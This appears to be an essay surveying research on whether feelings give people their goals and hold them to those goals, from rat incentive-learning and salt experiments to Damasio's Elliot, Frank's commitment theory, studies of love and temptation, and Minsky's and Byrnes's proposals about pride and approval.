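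*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports the same pattern with thirst. Thirty-two rats first tried a flavoured sugar or starch solution, half of them when thirsty and half when not. All then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. Before the test, half of each group could drink as much water as they wanted.

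| When the rats first tried the solution | State during the test | Lever presses, compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The rats in the third row were no longer thirsty, but they had never tried the drink in that state, and they kept working for it. The rats in the last row had tried it when they weren't thirsty, and they worked less for it. Each group had only eight rats, so the differences among the first three rows could be due to chance, but the difference between the last row and the others was statistically reliable.

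To test whether the rats in the last row had simply become less excited about the whole cage, Lopez and colleagues trained another 36 rats to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for another. When these rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the solution they had tried while not thirsty, so they had learned something about that particular drink.

This process is called incentive learning. It also works in the other direction, since rats that learned to press a lever while full don't press more when they are hungry for the first time. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reports similar results with warmth, sex and drugs. Burton and Balleine propose that bodily need isn't directly connected to the value an animal puts on a goal, and that the animal gives the goal a new value only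 after consuming it in the new state and responding to it emotionally.

In *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, Steven Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he set out, thirsty, to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. He had already acquired an aversion to watermelon, but he kept seeking it until he encountered it again.

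Balleine and Dickinson took this as a clue to the purpose of conscious feeling. On their view, the part of the mind that plans has access to the body's needs only through pleasant and unpleasant experiences, so a creature that plans has to feel. This would support the claim that feelings give us our goals. But the experiments show only that the rats needed contact with the drink. An unfelt signal that fired when the drink touched the tongue, and was weaker in a rat that wasn't thirsty, would produce the same results.

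### A taste for salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) reported a result that seems to conflict with this. They pushed a metal lever into each rat's cage while playing a sound, then squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and learned to turn away when the lever appeared. Sometimes they stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

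After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe shortage of sodium, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day, the researchers presented the lever again, but without salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed and nibbled it. They paid no more attention than before to a different lever that had never predicted anything. A few days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

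If an animal values things according to how those things felt in the past, these rats should have avoided the lever. The rats in the thirst experiments should have stopped pressing once they had drunk their fill if value depends on what the body needs now.

Burton and Balleine think the two kinds of experiment involve different mechanisms. The rats in the salt experiment were reacting to a cue, and Burton and Balleine believe such reactions are directly connected to the state of the body. Pressing a lever to obtain something is a deliberate action, which depends on a learned value. *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, by Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues, provides some support for this. When they blocked the receptors for dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, a cue for a reward no longer made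 rats approach it or work harder. But the drug didn't stop the rats from learning the value of a food in a new state of hunger.

Byrnes suggests that the delay matters more than the type of behaviour. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds, and the salt had always arrived when it withdrew. In the hunger experiments, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the food dispenser and open a flap. Balleine noticed that full rats that kept pressing the lever often didn't open the flap. Byrnes proposes that older parts of the brain contain inborn rules such as "salt is good when salt is short", but receive information only about what is about to happen, so even a few seconds of delay or distraction is enough to cut them off.

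Both explanations may be partly right. Behaviour at the flap can't be used to choose between them, because going to the flap could also be described as a reaction to a cue. On either account, bodily need directly controls how an animal responds to what is in front of it, but controls its plans only indirectly. If people are similar, someone could keep working towards something long after it stopped doing them any good, just because they hadn't sampled it recently.

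The salt result also weakens the idea that a drive has to come from remembered pleasure, because these rats had never enjoyed intense salt. They may have felt something new when they saw the lever. More than 80 per cent of them made the mouth movements that rats make when they taste something good, but mostly near the end of the lever's appearance, after they had begun to approach it.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

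Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and rats do much the same. Berridge uses these mouth movements to separate "liking", the positive reaction, from "wanting", the pull that a reward, or a cue for one, has on behaviour. Most people treat the two as the same thing. The inverted commas are there because neither has to be conscious.

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists, including Berridge, thought dopamine produced pleasure. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe how that changed in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Berridge and colleagues used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains important for reward. The rats never ate or drank of their own accord again. But when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal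 rats do. They could even learn to dislike the taste if illness followed it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats seek and eat more food without showing any more "liking" for it.

People seem to be similar. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them. Drugs that suppress dopamine make people want rewards less without reducing how much they like them. In Robinson and Berridge's account of addiction, repeated drug use in vulnerable people makes the dopamine system react more and more strongly to anything associated with the drug, so "wanting" grows while pleasure stays the same or fades. This would explain why some people go back to a drug months after withdrawal is over, even though they no longer expect to enjoy it.

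So pleasure alone doesn't supply a goal. The rats without dopamine would have starved next to food that they "liked". One could reply that the rats lacked a different feeling, craving, and that craving gives people the goal. Craving does often come before a relapse.

The best evidence against this reply comes from experiments with very small doses. In one, cocaine users could press one button for a low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said that both were placebos and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they described as a placebo, but wouldn't work for an actual placebo. These people seem to have chosen the drug without any pleasure or craving that they could report. Still, the choice was between two buttons in a laboratory, so the results don't show that anyone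 would rearrange their life for something they couldn't feel. The users may also have had some faint sensation they didn't think worth mentioning.

It's also unclear how often "wanting" and "liking" diverge outside a laboratory or an addiction. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls writes that when people eat one food until they are full, they rate its pleasantness as zero and lose the motivation to get it, though they usually still want other foods. Rolls regards it as normal for wanting and liking to change together in this way. Addiction researchers still disagree about how much the incentive-sensitization theory covers. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) examines whether it extends to opioids. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance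 use disorders* (2026) calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it largely leaves out what normally restrains motivation, such as frustration.

Treating "liking" as pleasure has a further problem. Rats still make these mouth movements after surgeons disconnect most of the brain above the brainstem, and so do babies born with little more than a brainstem. Either a brainstem is enough for pleasure, or the movements can occur without pleasure.

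### Smiles that nobody saw

If unfelt reactions can set goals, researchers should be able to produce them in healthy people. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (2005), Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger asked 39 students to say whether faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each face, a happy, neutral or angry face appeared for 16 milliseconds. The students then poured themselves as much of a lemon-lime drink as they wanted.

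The expressions made no reliable difference to students who weren't thirsty. For a very thirsty student, the researchers' statistical model gives 37 millilitres poured after angry faces, 58 after neutral ones and 79 after happy ones. The amounts drunk were 12, 29 and 46 millilitres. But the students' ratings of their own mood didn't change, even straight after the faces. When the researchers later asked the students which faces had flashed up, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

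In a second study with 29 students, thirsty people would pay about 38 cents for the drink after happy faces and about 10 cents after angry ones. The faces didn't change how delicious they found it, which fits the idea that "wanting" can increase without more "liking".

This experiment is weak evidence for unconscious emotion, although people often cite it as a demonstration and it would be important if it were solid. The samples were tiny, and the price estimates come from about half of the 29 students, because the effect disappeared in those who filled in a mood questionnaire first. In both studies, the effect also disappeared in a later round, when the researchers switched to the opposite expression.

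*Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior* (Winkielman and Gogolushko, 2018) repeated the basic procedure with 50 students, and happy faces again led to more drinking than angry ones, whether or not people could see them clearly. This is encouraging, but Winkielman led both projects, and no independent laboratory seems to have published a direct replication. Many other experiments with hidden or unobtrusive prompts have failed to replicate with larger samples. *Unconscious Emotions* (2021), a critique of this evidence from Replication Index, reports that its author couldn't produce similar effects and found it impossible to hide smiling faces on a computer screen. If some students glimpsed the smiles, they may also have felt something. The cocaine and morphine results are better evidence for unfelt motivation than the drinking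 experiment.

### Elliot

The best-known patient in this debate is a man the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was in his thirties, with a family and a good job, when surgeons removed a brain tumour along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. The damage was mainly to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

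Afterwards he still scored well on tests of intelligence and memory, but at work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort papers by date or by size. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, and so did a second one.

Damasio noticed that Elliot told this story without any sign of distress. Elliot said that subjects that used to move him no longer did. In the laboratory, he could think of sensible ways to deal with a social problem and predict what each would lead to. But after one session he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

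Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When something turns out well or badly, the body reacts, and the brain learns to reproduce part of that reaction when a similar option comes up. The reproduced reaction marks some options as bad before a person has reasoned about them. Without these markers, all the ways of sorting the papers seem about equally good.

Elliot still went to work and tried to make money, so he still had some goals, but he could no longer give each one its proper weight and keep to it. This suggests that emotional reactions matter more for staying loyal to goals than for having them, if his loss of feeling was the cause. But the damaged region may be where the brain compares the values of different options, in which case the injury would have caused his emotional flatness and his bad decisions separately. People with this kind of damage also don't have weaker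 emotions in every situation. Koenigs and Tranel (2007) found that seven of them were more likely than healthy people to turn down unfair offers of money, as if the offers made them especially angry.

### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara designed a card game to study problems like Elliot's in the laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Each card wins $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D, but some cards also carry a fine. Over ten cards from A or B, the fines total $1,250, so the player loses $250 overall. Over ten cards from C or D, the fines total $250, so the player gains $250.

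In 1997 Bechara and colleagues published the most famous version, with ten healthy players and six patients with ventromedial damage. They measured how much each person sweated before each choice, and regularly stopped the game to ask what the person thought was going on. The healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks, and to avoid those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. The patients showed no such increase in sweating and kept choosing the bad decks. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose them.

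Maia and McClelland (2004) thought the questions had been too vague. They asked healthy players to rate each deck and estimate what they would win or lose with it. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough about the decks to explain their choices. So the game doesn't show that bodily reactions guide people before they have any conscious knowledge.

Another, simpler explanation for the patients' choices is that they may have had trouble changing their minds. Deck B has no fine until the ninth card, so a player who starts with it is $800 ahead before the first fine, and then has to give up a habit that has been paying off. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the large fines came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. Trouble changing their minds would still be a failure to adjust a goal to new outcomes, but it needn't involve missing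 feelings.

In reply to Maia and McClelland, Bechara and colleagues pointed to the patients who understood the game but still chose badly. If knowledge were enough, these patients should have done better. This is a reasonable point, but it is based on only three of six patients. With a sample that small, the true proportion of such patients could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent.

The game was not a good test of *conscious* feeling, because Damasio allows somatic markers to work unconsciously. The 1997 result was exciting because the players' skin seemed to react before they knew which choices were better. If that interpretation had held up, it would have been evidence that unfelt reactions can direct a person's choices.

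### People who start almost nothing

Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to start actions, can have a stranger effect than Elliot's brain damage did. The neurologist Dominique Laplane described people who would sit in the same place for hours without doing or saying anything. When he asked what they had been thinking about, they answered that they had been thinking about nothing. One man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move.

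Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit, or loss of psychic self-activation. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* lists its main features as an almost complete lack of initiative, a feeling of "mental emptiness", loss of interest in things the person used to care about, and emotional flatness. Prompting from someone else temporarily reverses it. Many patients also have trouble with planning and reasoning, but some don't, so these problems can't be the whole explanation. Most patients don't regain their initiative, even years later.

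A person with this condition can still pursue a goal that someone else supplies. Schmidt and colleagues (2008) asked 13 patients to squeeze a grip. The patients could squeeze harder when told to, but offering them more money made little difference to their force, although their sweating suggested that they still registered the larger sums.

This looks like a loss of "wanting", and a case that Adam and colleagues published in 2013 supports that interpretation. Their patient had become profoundly apathetic after strokes in the basal ganglia on both sides of his brain. He became more active and sociable on a drug that imitates dopamine, and rewards began to affect his behaviour again.

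The patients who report an empty mind presumably also lack the *feeling* of wanting. Other people with brain injuries have trouble starting things but still talk about their plans and goals. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* reports that they often know what they want to do but lack the drive to begin. So a sincere goal isn't enough to produce action. What they lack fits the definition of a drive better than that of a feeling, though someone who feels a weak desire might describe their experience in much the same way.

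Cases like these can refute general claims. Elliot shows that a person can have a high IQ and still be unable to run their life, and Laplane's patients show that someone can be able to do a thing, with nothing preventing it, and not do it. But the cases are much weaker evidence about which loss caused which symptom, because strokes and tumours can damage several brain functions at once. For example, *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome Following Bilateral Thalamic and Right Putaminal Stroke* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who lacked initiative, but who also had trouble with planning and made up false memories. Doctors also tend to write up their most striking patients, and rarely have measurements from before the injury. The man who recovered on the dopamine drug is more informative than most single cases, because the researchers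 could compare his behaviour with and without the drug.

### Does the feeling have to be conscious?

Damasio separates emotions, which are bodily reactions, from feelings, which are the conscious experience of those reactions. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), he argues that emotions can handle familiar problems without consciousness, but that feeling them lets an animal plan for new ones. For example, a frightened animal runs away, but if it also knows it is frightened, it can avoid the place the next day.

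In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that each bodily need has its own feeling because the body has to keep track of its needs separately. It can't attend to them all at once, and food can't make up for a lack of air. Solms thinks a need becomes conscious when the creature has to do something about it that it can't do automatically. People breathe all day without noticing, but in a room full of smoke they feel an overwhelming need for air and have to find a way out that they may never have used before.

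Solms cites children born without most of their cortex as evidence that these feelings come from the brainstem, because the children smile, laugh and fuss at appropriate moments. But these reactions, like the mouth movements of Berridge's rats, don't prove that feelings accompany them.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who did much of the work on how the brain detects threats, disagrees with both of them about what feelings do. He thinks that "survival circuits" produce freezing, fleeing and a racing heart without conscious fear, which the cortex constructs separately when a person interprets their situation. Threatening pictures can produce bodily reactions even in people who report seeing nothing. LeDoux also points out that drugs that make rats less timid have often disappointed as treatments for anxiety in people, as one would expect if timid behaviour and felt anxiety had different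 causes.

People with damage to the amygdala, which LeDoux's circuits depend on, show how hard it is to decide between these views. One woman whose amygdala was destroyed on both sides was almost fearless with snakes and in a haunted house. But when Feinstein and colleagues (2013) had her and two similar patients inhale air high in carbon dioxide, all three panicked. LeDoux takes this to show that the amygdala isn't the source of felt fear. The result also fits Solms's view that a lack of air produces its own feeling, and that a person who has this feeling immediately wants to breathe. But it doesn't show that the feeling produced the wish to breathe, since the same alarm signal in the brainstem could have caused both.

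LeDoux seems to be right about quick reactions and simple choices. People choose drug doses too low to feel, and rats approach a salt lever before they have had any pleasant experience of salt. There is no comparable evidence for goals that take planning. In Balleine and Dickinson's experiments, such goals changed only after the animal had consumed the reward again, and neither side has shown whether that experience had to be conscious. Recent theory doesn't settle the question either. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025), much like the models of evolved reward, treats an innate reward as an outcome with a positive number attached.

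One way to test whether people need conscious feelings to revise a goal would be to change what the goal is worth to them without their noticing. Burton and Balleine mention that rats come to prefer a taste when researchers pair it with nutrients delivered straight to the gut, so the pleasure doesn't have to come from the mouth. The rats might still feel better afterwards, but people could say whether they felt any different. If someone noticed no difference after an infusion but still dropped a plan made the day before to get that food, conscious feeling would not be necessary for revising a goal. If people changed the plan only when they noticed something, Balleine and Dickinson's view would look much stronger.

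## How feelings hold people to a goal over time

A woman who decides in September to learn the violin and is still practising in March has turned down more enjoyable evenings, paid for lessons and put up with sounding terrible. She has also avoided a less obvious way of failing, which is to decide in November that she only ever wanted to understand music a bit better. People often don't notice when they change a goal like this, because the new one feels like something they have already achieved.

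To stay loyal to a goal, people need something that keeps them committed when the goal stops being attractive. Feelings can change by the hour, but the economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger, guilt and love can hold people to a course they would abandon if they relied on calculation alone.

Part of Frank's theory is that feelings can counteract impatience. Suppose a shopkeeper can cheat a customer out of $50 today but will lose $100 of trade next year as a result. If a dollar next year feels like 40 cents now, the loss feels like $40, and he cheats. If he would also feel guilty straight away, and the guilt is as unpleasant as losing $20, he stays honest and ends up richer. Making him more patient would be simpler, but according to *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), Frank's answer is that evolution modifies what is already there and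 doesn't find perfect solutions.

The more original part of the theory applies even to people who are perfectly patient.

### The stolen briefcase

In one of Frank's examples, a thief steals a man's $200 briefcase. The man can get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in pay. A calm victim lets the thief keep it, because losing $200 is better than losing $300. A thief who knows the victim is calm can therefore steal the briefcase without expecting to be taken to court.

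Suppose the man gets so angry that letting the thief go would feel as bad as losing another $150. Giving up now feels like losing $350, so he goes to court and ends up $100 poorer than a calm man would. But a thief who knows about his temper will expect to go to jail, and will probably rob somebody else.

If the angry man's temper deters a proportion *d* of would-be thieves, he loses an average of $300 × (1 − *d*) per would-be thief, while the calm man loses $200. The angry man does better if *d* is more than one third. If his temper deters nine thieves in ten, his average loss is $30. If nobody knows about his temper, *d* is zero and he loses $100 more than the calm man every time.

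So the benefit comes entirely from what other people expect him to do. Collins describes this in *Emotions* as a change in the payoffs that makes a threat credible. A calm man could threaten to prosecute, but once the briefcase was gone he would have no reason to follow through unless he thought other thieves would hear about it.

Guilt can help people in a similar way. Suppose a woman can give a stranger $3, which will double to $6, and the stranger then decides how much to return. If the stranger feels no guilt, he will keep everything, so she gives him nothing. If she knows he would feel too guilty to return less than $4, she gives him the $3. She ends up with $4 instead of $3, and he gets $2 instead of nothing. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, therefore sees an advantage in being known to blush, even though a blush can give away a lie.

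Frank compares love to a lease, a comparison that Gelbart, Walter and colleagues (2025) explain in *The function of love*. A landlord would like to evict a tenant whenever someone offers more rent, and the tenant would like to leave whenever a cheaper flat comes up. Neither could rely on the other, so they sign a contract. Couples have the same problem. Frank writes that a wife who married for the best available bargain would leave if the actor Tom Selleck moved in next door and was single, while a wife who married for love might well stay.

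This qualifies the earlier conclusion that a perfect reasoner who wanted only to spread her genes would have no use for human drives. Other people could predict that she would drop a lawsuit, a bargain or a husband as soon as doing so would help spread her genes, so they would trust and fear her less. She might have more descendants if people knew she had feelings she couldn't overrule.

Being known for a bad temper also has costs. Thieves avoid the angry man, but employers and business partners may avoid him too.

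### Can people fake it?

One objection is that someone who only looked angry would do even better than someone who was angry. He would frighten off thieves without ever having to spend a day in court. Likewise, a cheat who looked as if he would feel guilty could win people's trust and then keep the money. If faking is easy, fakers should spread until nobody believes anyone's feelings.

Frank replies that emotions are hard to fake, and that people would stop relying on them if they weren't. He also argues that honest people and cheats can coexist. In his example, two honest partners earn $4 each and two cheats earn $2 each. When a cheat works with an honest person, the cheat earns $6 and the honest person gets nothing. An honest person can pay $1 to examine possible partners closely enough to find another honest one.

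If a proportion *h* of people are honest and nobody checks, honest people earn 4*h* dollars on average. Cheats earn 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) dollars, which is always $2 more, so they become more common. But once *h* falls below three quarters, honest people earn less than $3 by trusting everyone, so it makes sense for them to pay for the check. They then work only with each other and earn $3 after paying for it, while cheats have to work with other cheats and earn $2. Honest people then become more common again, so the population stays near three-quarters honest.

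The argument assumes that people can easily check whether someone is trustworthy. Collins isn't convinced, because many psychopaths seem trustworthy. If cheats do badly mainly because people eventually find them out, then reputation keeps people honest, and visible emotion adds less.

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object to the game theory instead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. But someone whose guilt makes them prefer honesty with an honest partner is in a different game, an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Ross and Dumouchel think emotions can commit people in games like this, but not in true prisoner's dilemmas. If so, it is misleading to say that a feeling forces people to act against what they want. The angry man wants to see the thief in court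 and isn't struggling against a wish to drop the case.

### Anger and unfair offers

Economists often study this kind of anger with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money. The other can accept the offer, or reject it and leave both with nothing. Someone who only wanted money would accept a dollar out of ten, but many people reject offers like that, even from strangers they will never meet again. Chimpanzees in a similar game have accepted nearly any offer.

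Some evidence suggests that emotion plays a part in rejecting unfair offers. Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned players' brains and found that the anterior insula, a region that also responds to pain and disgust, was more active when people went on to reject an unfair offer. Xiao and Houser (2005) let some players send a message along with their decision, and these players rejected very low offers about half as often as players who couldn't send one. Perhaps some of the players who couldn't send a message wanted to express their anger more than they wanted to punish anyone, and would have accepted the money if they could have expressed it another way.

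None of this tests whether anger benefits the angry person. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment that comes closer. People played an online ultimatum game for a dollar. Before making an offer, they saw a written demand from the other player and a short video of her face, either angry or neutral. They offered more if she looked angry when she demanded 70 per cent, but her expression made no difference to the average offer when she demanded 50 per cent. People already expect players to reject less than half, so her threat to do so was believable without anger.

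Frank's theory predicts this pattern. But the woman in the video was an actress sending a prepared message, and a face she had trained to make was enough to get more money from strangers. That is some evidence against the claim that anger is hard to fake. Frank could answer that a short video is a poor test, because people normally learn about someone's temper over years.

Reed and DeScioli also filmed people talking before a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether their smiles looked genuine or put on, so even smiles that anyone can produce carried some information. Their partners weren't reliably more likely to cooperate in return, although partners in some other experiments were. *Emotions and the micro-foundations of commitment problems* (Renshon, Lee and Tingley, 2017) reports two laboratory experiments in which emotionally aroused people were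 less prone to commitment problems, where a deal fails because people can't trust each other to keep it.

### Love and the attractive stranger

*Love, desire, and the suppression of thoughts of romantic alternatives* (Gonzaga, Haselton and colleagues, 2008) tested whether love helps people ignore other possible partners. The participants were 120 students in relationships. Each student chose the most attractive person from a set of photographs and wrote about why that person was attractive and what a perfect first meeting would be like.

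The students then wrote two more essays. Some wrote about feeling love for their partner, some about feeling sexual desire for their partner, and some about whatever came to mind. In one essay they had to try not to think about the attractive stranger, and in the other they could think about the stranger freely. They put a tick on the page whenever they thought of the stranger. Earlier research had found that people who suppress a thought often have it more afterwards, and Gonzaga and colleagues expected love to prevent this rebound.

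| What students wrote about | Average ticks when free to think of the stranger, after an essay spent suppressing the thought | Average ticks when free to think of the stranger, with no suppression beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Love for their partner | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Desire for their partner | 2.10 | 1.45 |
| Anything | 3.90 | 3.55 |

After suppressing thoughts of the stranger, students who had written about love had far fewer such thoughts than the other students did. They also remembered fewer details of what made the stranger attractive (4.6, compared with 6.4 in each of the other groups), but about as many other details, such as clothing. The love and desire groups were both thinking about their partners, so distraction alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

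The result is less clear than it sounds, partly because each figure in the table comes from only about 20 students. The students who could write about anything showed hardly any rebound (3.90 against 3.55), so there was little for love to prevent. Among those who hadn't yet tried to suppress the thought, the love group thought about the stranger slightly more than the desire group, though that difference could easily be chance. Gonzaga also worked for the dating company eHarmony at the time, as the paper discloses.

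Other experiments had similar results, though they weren't replications of this one. Maner, Rouby and Gonzaga (2008) found that people who had been thinking about love paid less attention to attractive faces. In *The implicit cognition of relationship maintenance* (2008), prompts about mating made single people look more at attractive members of the opposite sex, but people in committed relationships didn't respond this way. This doesn't show that love caused the difference, because people in relationships also differ from single people in other ways.

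Gonzaga and colleagues suggest that many moments of love add up to keep a couple together, though they think any one moment does little. Their experiment couldn't test this cumulative effect.

Gelbart and colleagues disagree that love makes people less interested in others. If love protects a relationship from temptation, they argue, it should stay the same or get stronger when better alternatives are available. They asked members of couples to describe their ideal partner, then calculated what proportion of the other people in the sample matched that ideal less closely than their actual partner did. In samples of 382 and 1,044 people, those with better alternatives felt less love. In a third sample, 332 people answered the questions again a year later, and love tended to fall when a partner compared less well with the alternatives than before. The results were similar when the researchers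 used partners' descriptions of themselves, so they weren't simply due to people in love exaggerating their partners' qualities.

This is a serious problem for the idea of love as blind devotion, but Frank's theory doesn't need love to be that strong. A lease can keep a tenant in place without getting stricter whenever a nicer flat comes up. Similarly, love could weaken a little as alternatives improve and still keep people from leaving when a cold calculation would favour it. The links between love and alternatives were also fairly weak, and the "alternatives" were other people in a survey who hadn't shown any interest. The couples in the third sample had typically been together for 40 years, and the researchers left out those who separated during the study, the cases in which loyalty failed.

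Gelbart and colleagues suggest that love works mainly by discouraging other people from pursuing the person who feels it. At the 2024 Olympics, the badminton player Liu Yuchen proposed in public with a ring from a company that sells each customer only one in a lifetime. Anyone else who might have been interested now knows they can never have such a ring from him. In the researchers' final study, the more an act showed love for a partner, the less interested other people were in pursuing the person who did it. If this is right, love gets people to make a commitment, and the reactions of others then help hold them to it.

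### Pride, shame and adopted goals

Anger, guilt and love are mostly about other people. But people are also loyal to abstract goals that nobody is born wanting, such as being a good scientist or keeping a religious fast, so something has to make them care about these goals.

In *Attachments and Goals*, the computer scientist Minsky (2005) illustrates one proposal with an invented child, Carol, who is trying to fill a cup with mud. She fails with a fork and succeeds with a spoon, so she learns a better method. When a stranger scolds her, she is frightened and perhaps learns to play somewhere else. But when her mother scolds her for the mess, Carol feels ashamed and concludes that she shouldn't have wanted to play with mud. If her mother had praised her, she would have felt proud, and playing with mud would have become more important to her.

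In Minsky's view, ordinary success and failure teach people how to reach their goals, while pride and shame change the goals themselves. Praise or blame has this effect only when it comes from someone a child is attached to, whom Minsky calls an "imprimer". Otherwise, strangers could change children's goals for their own benefit. As children grow up, they learn to predict what their imprimers would say, and can feel proud or ashamed even when alone. Minsky thinks this may be what we call conscience. Predicting these reactions also helps people persist, because they hope to please their imprimers or are afraid of disappointing them.

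Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related proposal in 2025. He thinks people are born with an "Approval Reward", a part of the brain's reward system that responds to how other people seem to feel about them. It is rewarding when a friend who is paying attention to you seems pleased, and unpleasant when they seem displeased. He thinks the brain reacts the same way when you imagine what your friends, or people you admire, would think.

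Pride could explain how people stick to plans whose rewards are years away. Someone saving for a car gives up things they would enjoy now, but Byrnes thinks they immediately feel proud of being the sort of person who saves. They may tell their friends about it, or imagine telling them. Similarly, an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor has never been one, but can feel good today about signing up for a chemistry class.

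Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people disown some of their wants. A person on a diet may want a sweet but wish they didn't. The want for the sweet comes from the drive to eat, and the wish to be rid of it comes mostly from imagining what people they admire would think. People describe the first as an "urge" and the second as what they *really* want. On Byrnes's account both come from rewards, so the difference isn't one between feeling and reason. (Some philosophers think a person's genuine goals are the ones they endorse on reflection.)

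Both proposals are mostly hypothesis. There is good evidence that attachment matters. Minsky cites research in which six-month-old monkeys that spent six days apart from their mothers still behaved differently two years later. But this doesn't show that a mother's disapproval changes what a child wants, rather than just what the child does while she is watching. Minsky admits that nobody has found the part of the brain responsible. Byrnes suggests that it involves small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and other basic needs, but this is also a guess. Many people do feel proud of things that nobody else sees. That fits both proposals, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people learn that certain behaviour usually earns rewards.

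If Minsky is right, the people who raised you should have special power over your values, and the values they gave you should be hard to replace later, whereas Byrnes's proposal implies that a new set of friends could change your values at almost any age. Researchers could test these predictions by following adults who join a religious order or an army, to see which of their goals change and which come back after they leave.

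### Loyalty without the feeling

Even if some feelings hold people to their goals, others lead people to abandon them. Craving can bring someone back to a drug they have sworn off, boredom can make a violinist quit, and infatuation with someone else can break up a marriage. *Pair-Bonded Relationships and Romantic Alternatives* contrasts the research on how couples protect their relationships with a large body of work showing that people in committed relationships often desire someone else.

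People also keep promises they no longer feel like keeping. A man who has agreed to help a friend move house may wake up on Saturday with no wish to go, and go anyway. He would probably feel guilty if he stayed in bed, which could explain why he goes. But if we assume a hidden feeling whenever someone keeps a promise, no behaviour could count against the theory.

Vanberg (2008) tested whether people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others. Pairs of players talked before a game, and many promised to be generous. Vanberg then gave some of them a new partner, who had often received a similar promise from someone else. The new partners expected just as much generosity, but players were more generous when they had made the promise themselves. So they weren't only trying to avoid disappointing people. They may have felt bound by their own word, or expected to feel guilty about breaking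 it, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these motives.

The philosopher Richard Holton gives judgement a larger role. He thinks people keep resolutions by refusing to reconsider them. Someone who has resolved to run every morning doesn't ask at six o'clock whether running is worth it, because they know they would say no. Habit can make this refusal unnecessary. Galla and Duckworth (2015) found that people with good self-control rely heavily on good habits, which suggests they spend less time fighting temptation than one might think.

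Other people also help hold a person to a goal. In *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice*, Grasmick and Bursik distinguish three deterrents to breaking the law: legal punishment, losing the respect of people who matter to you, and your own guilt or shame. Only the last has to be a feeling, though losing respect is usually unpleasant too. Collins makes a similar point about Frank's theory, noting that people respond to the chance of getting caught, and that more intelligent people tend to be more trustworthy without, as far as Collins can see, being more emotional.

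But judgement alone often fails to guide what people do. Byrnes points out that people who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, although they know the consequences. Laplane's patients could act when someone prompted them but started almost nothing themselves, which also suggests that knowing what to do isn't enough. The most plausible view is that feelings make a goal important enough for someone to form a resolution or a habit, which can then keep them working toward the goal on days when the feeling is absent. It is less clear how long the resolution or habit can keep them going if the feeling never comes back.

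### Goals that drift

Many goals still change over decades. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or how much they expected them to change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than slightly younger people predicted. People seem to underestimate how much they will change, though they may also have exaggerated how much they had already changed.

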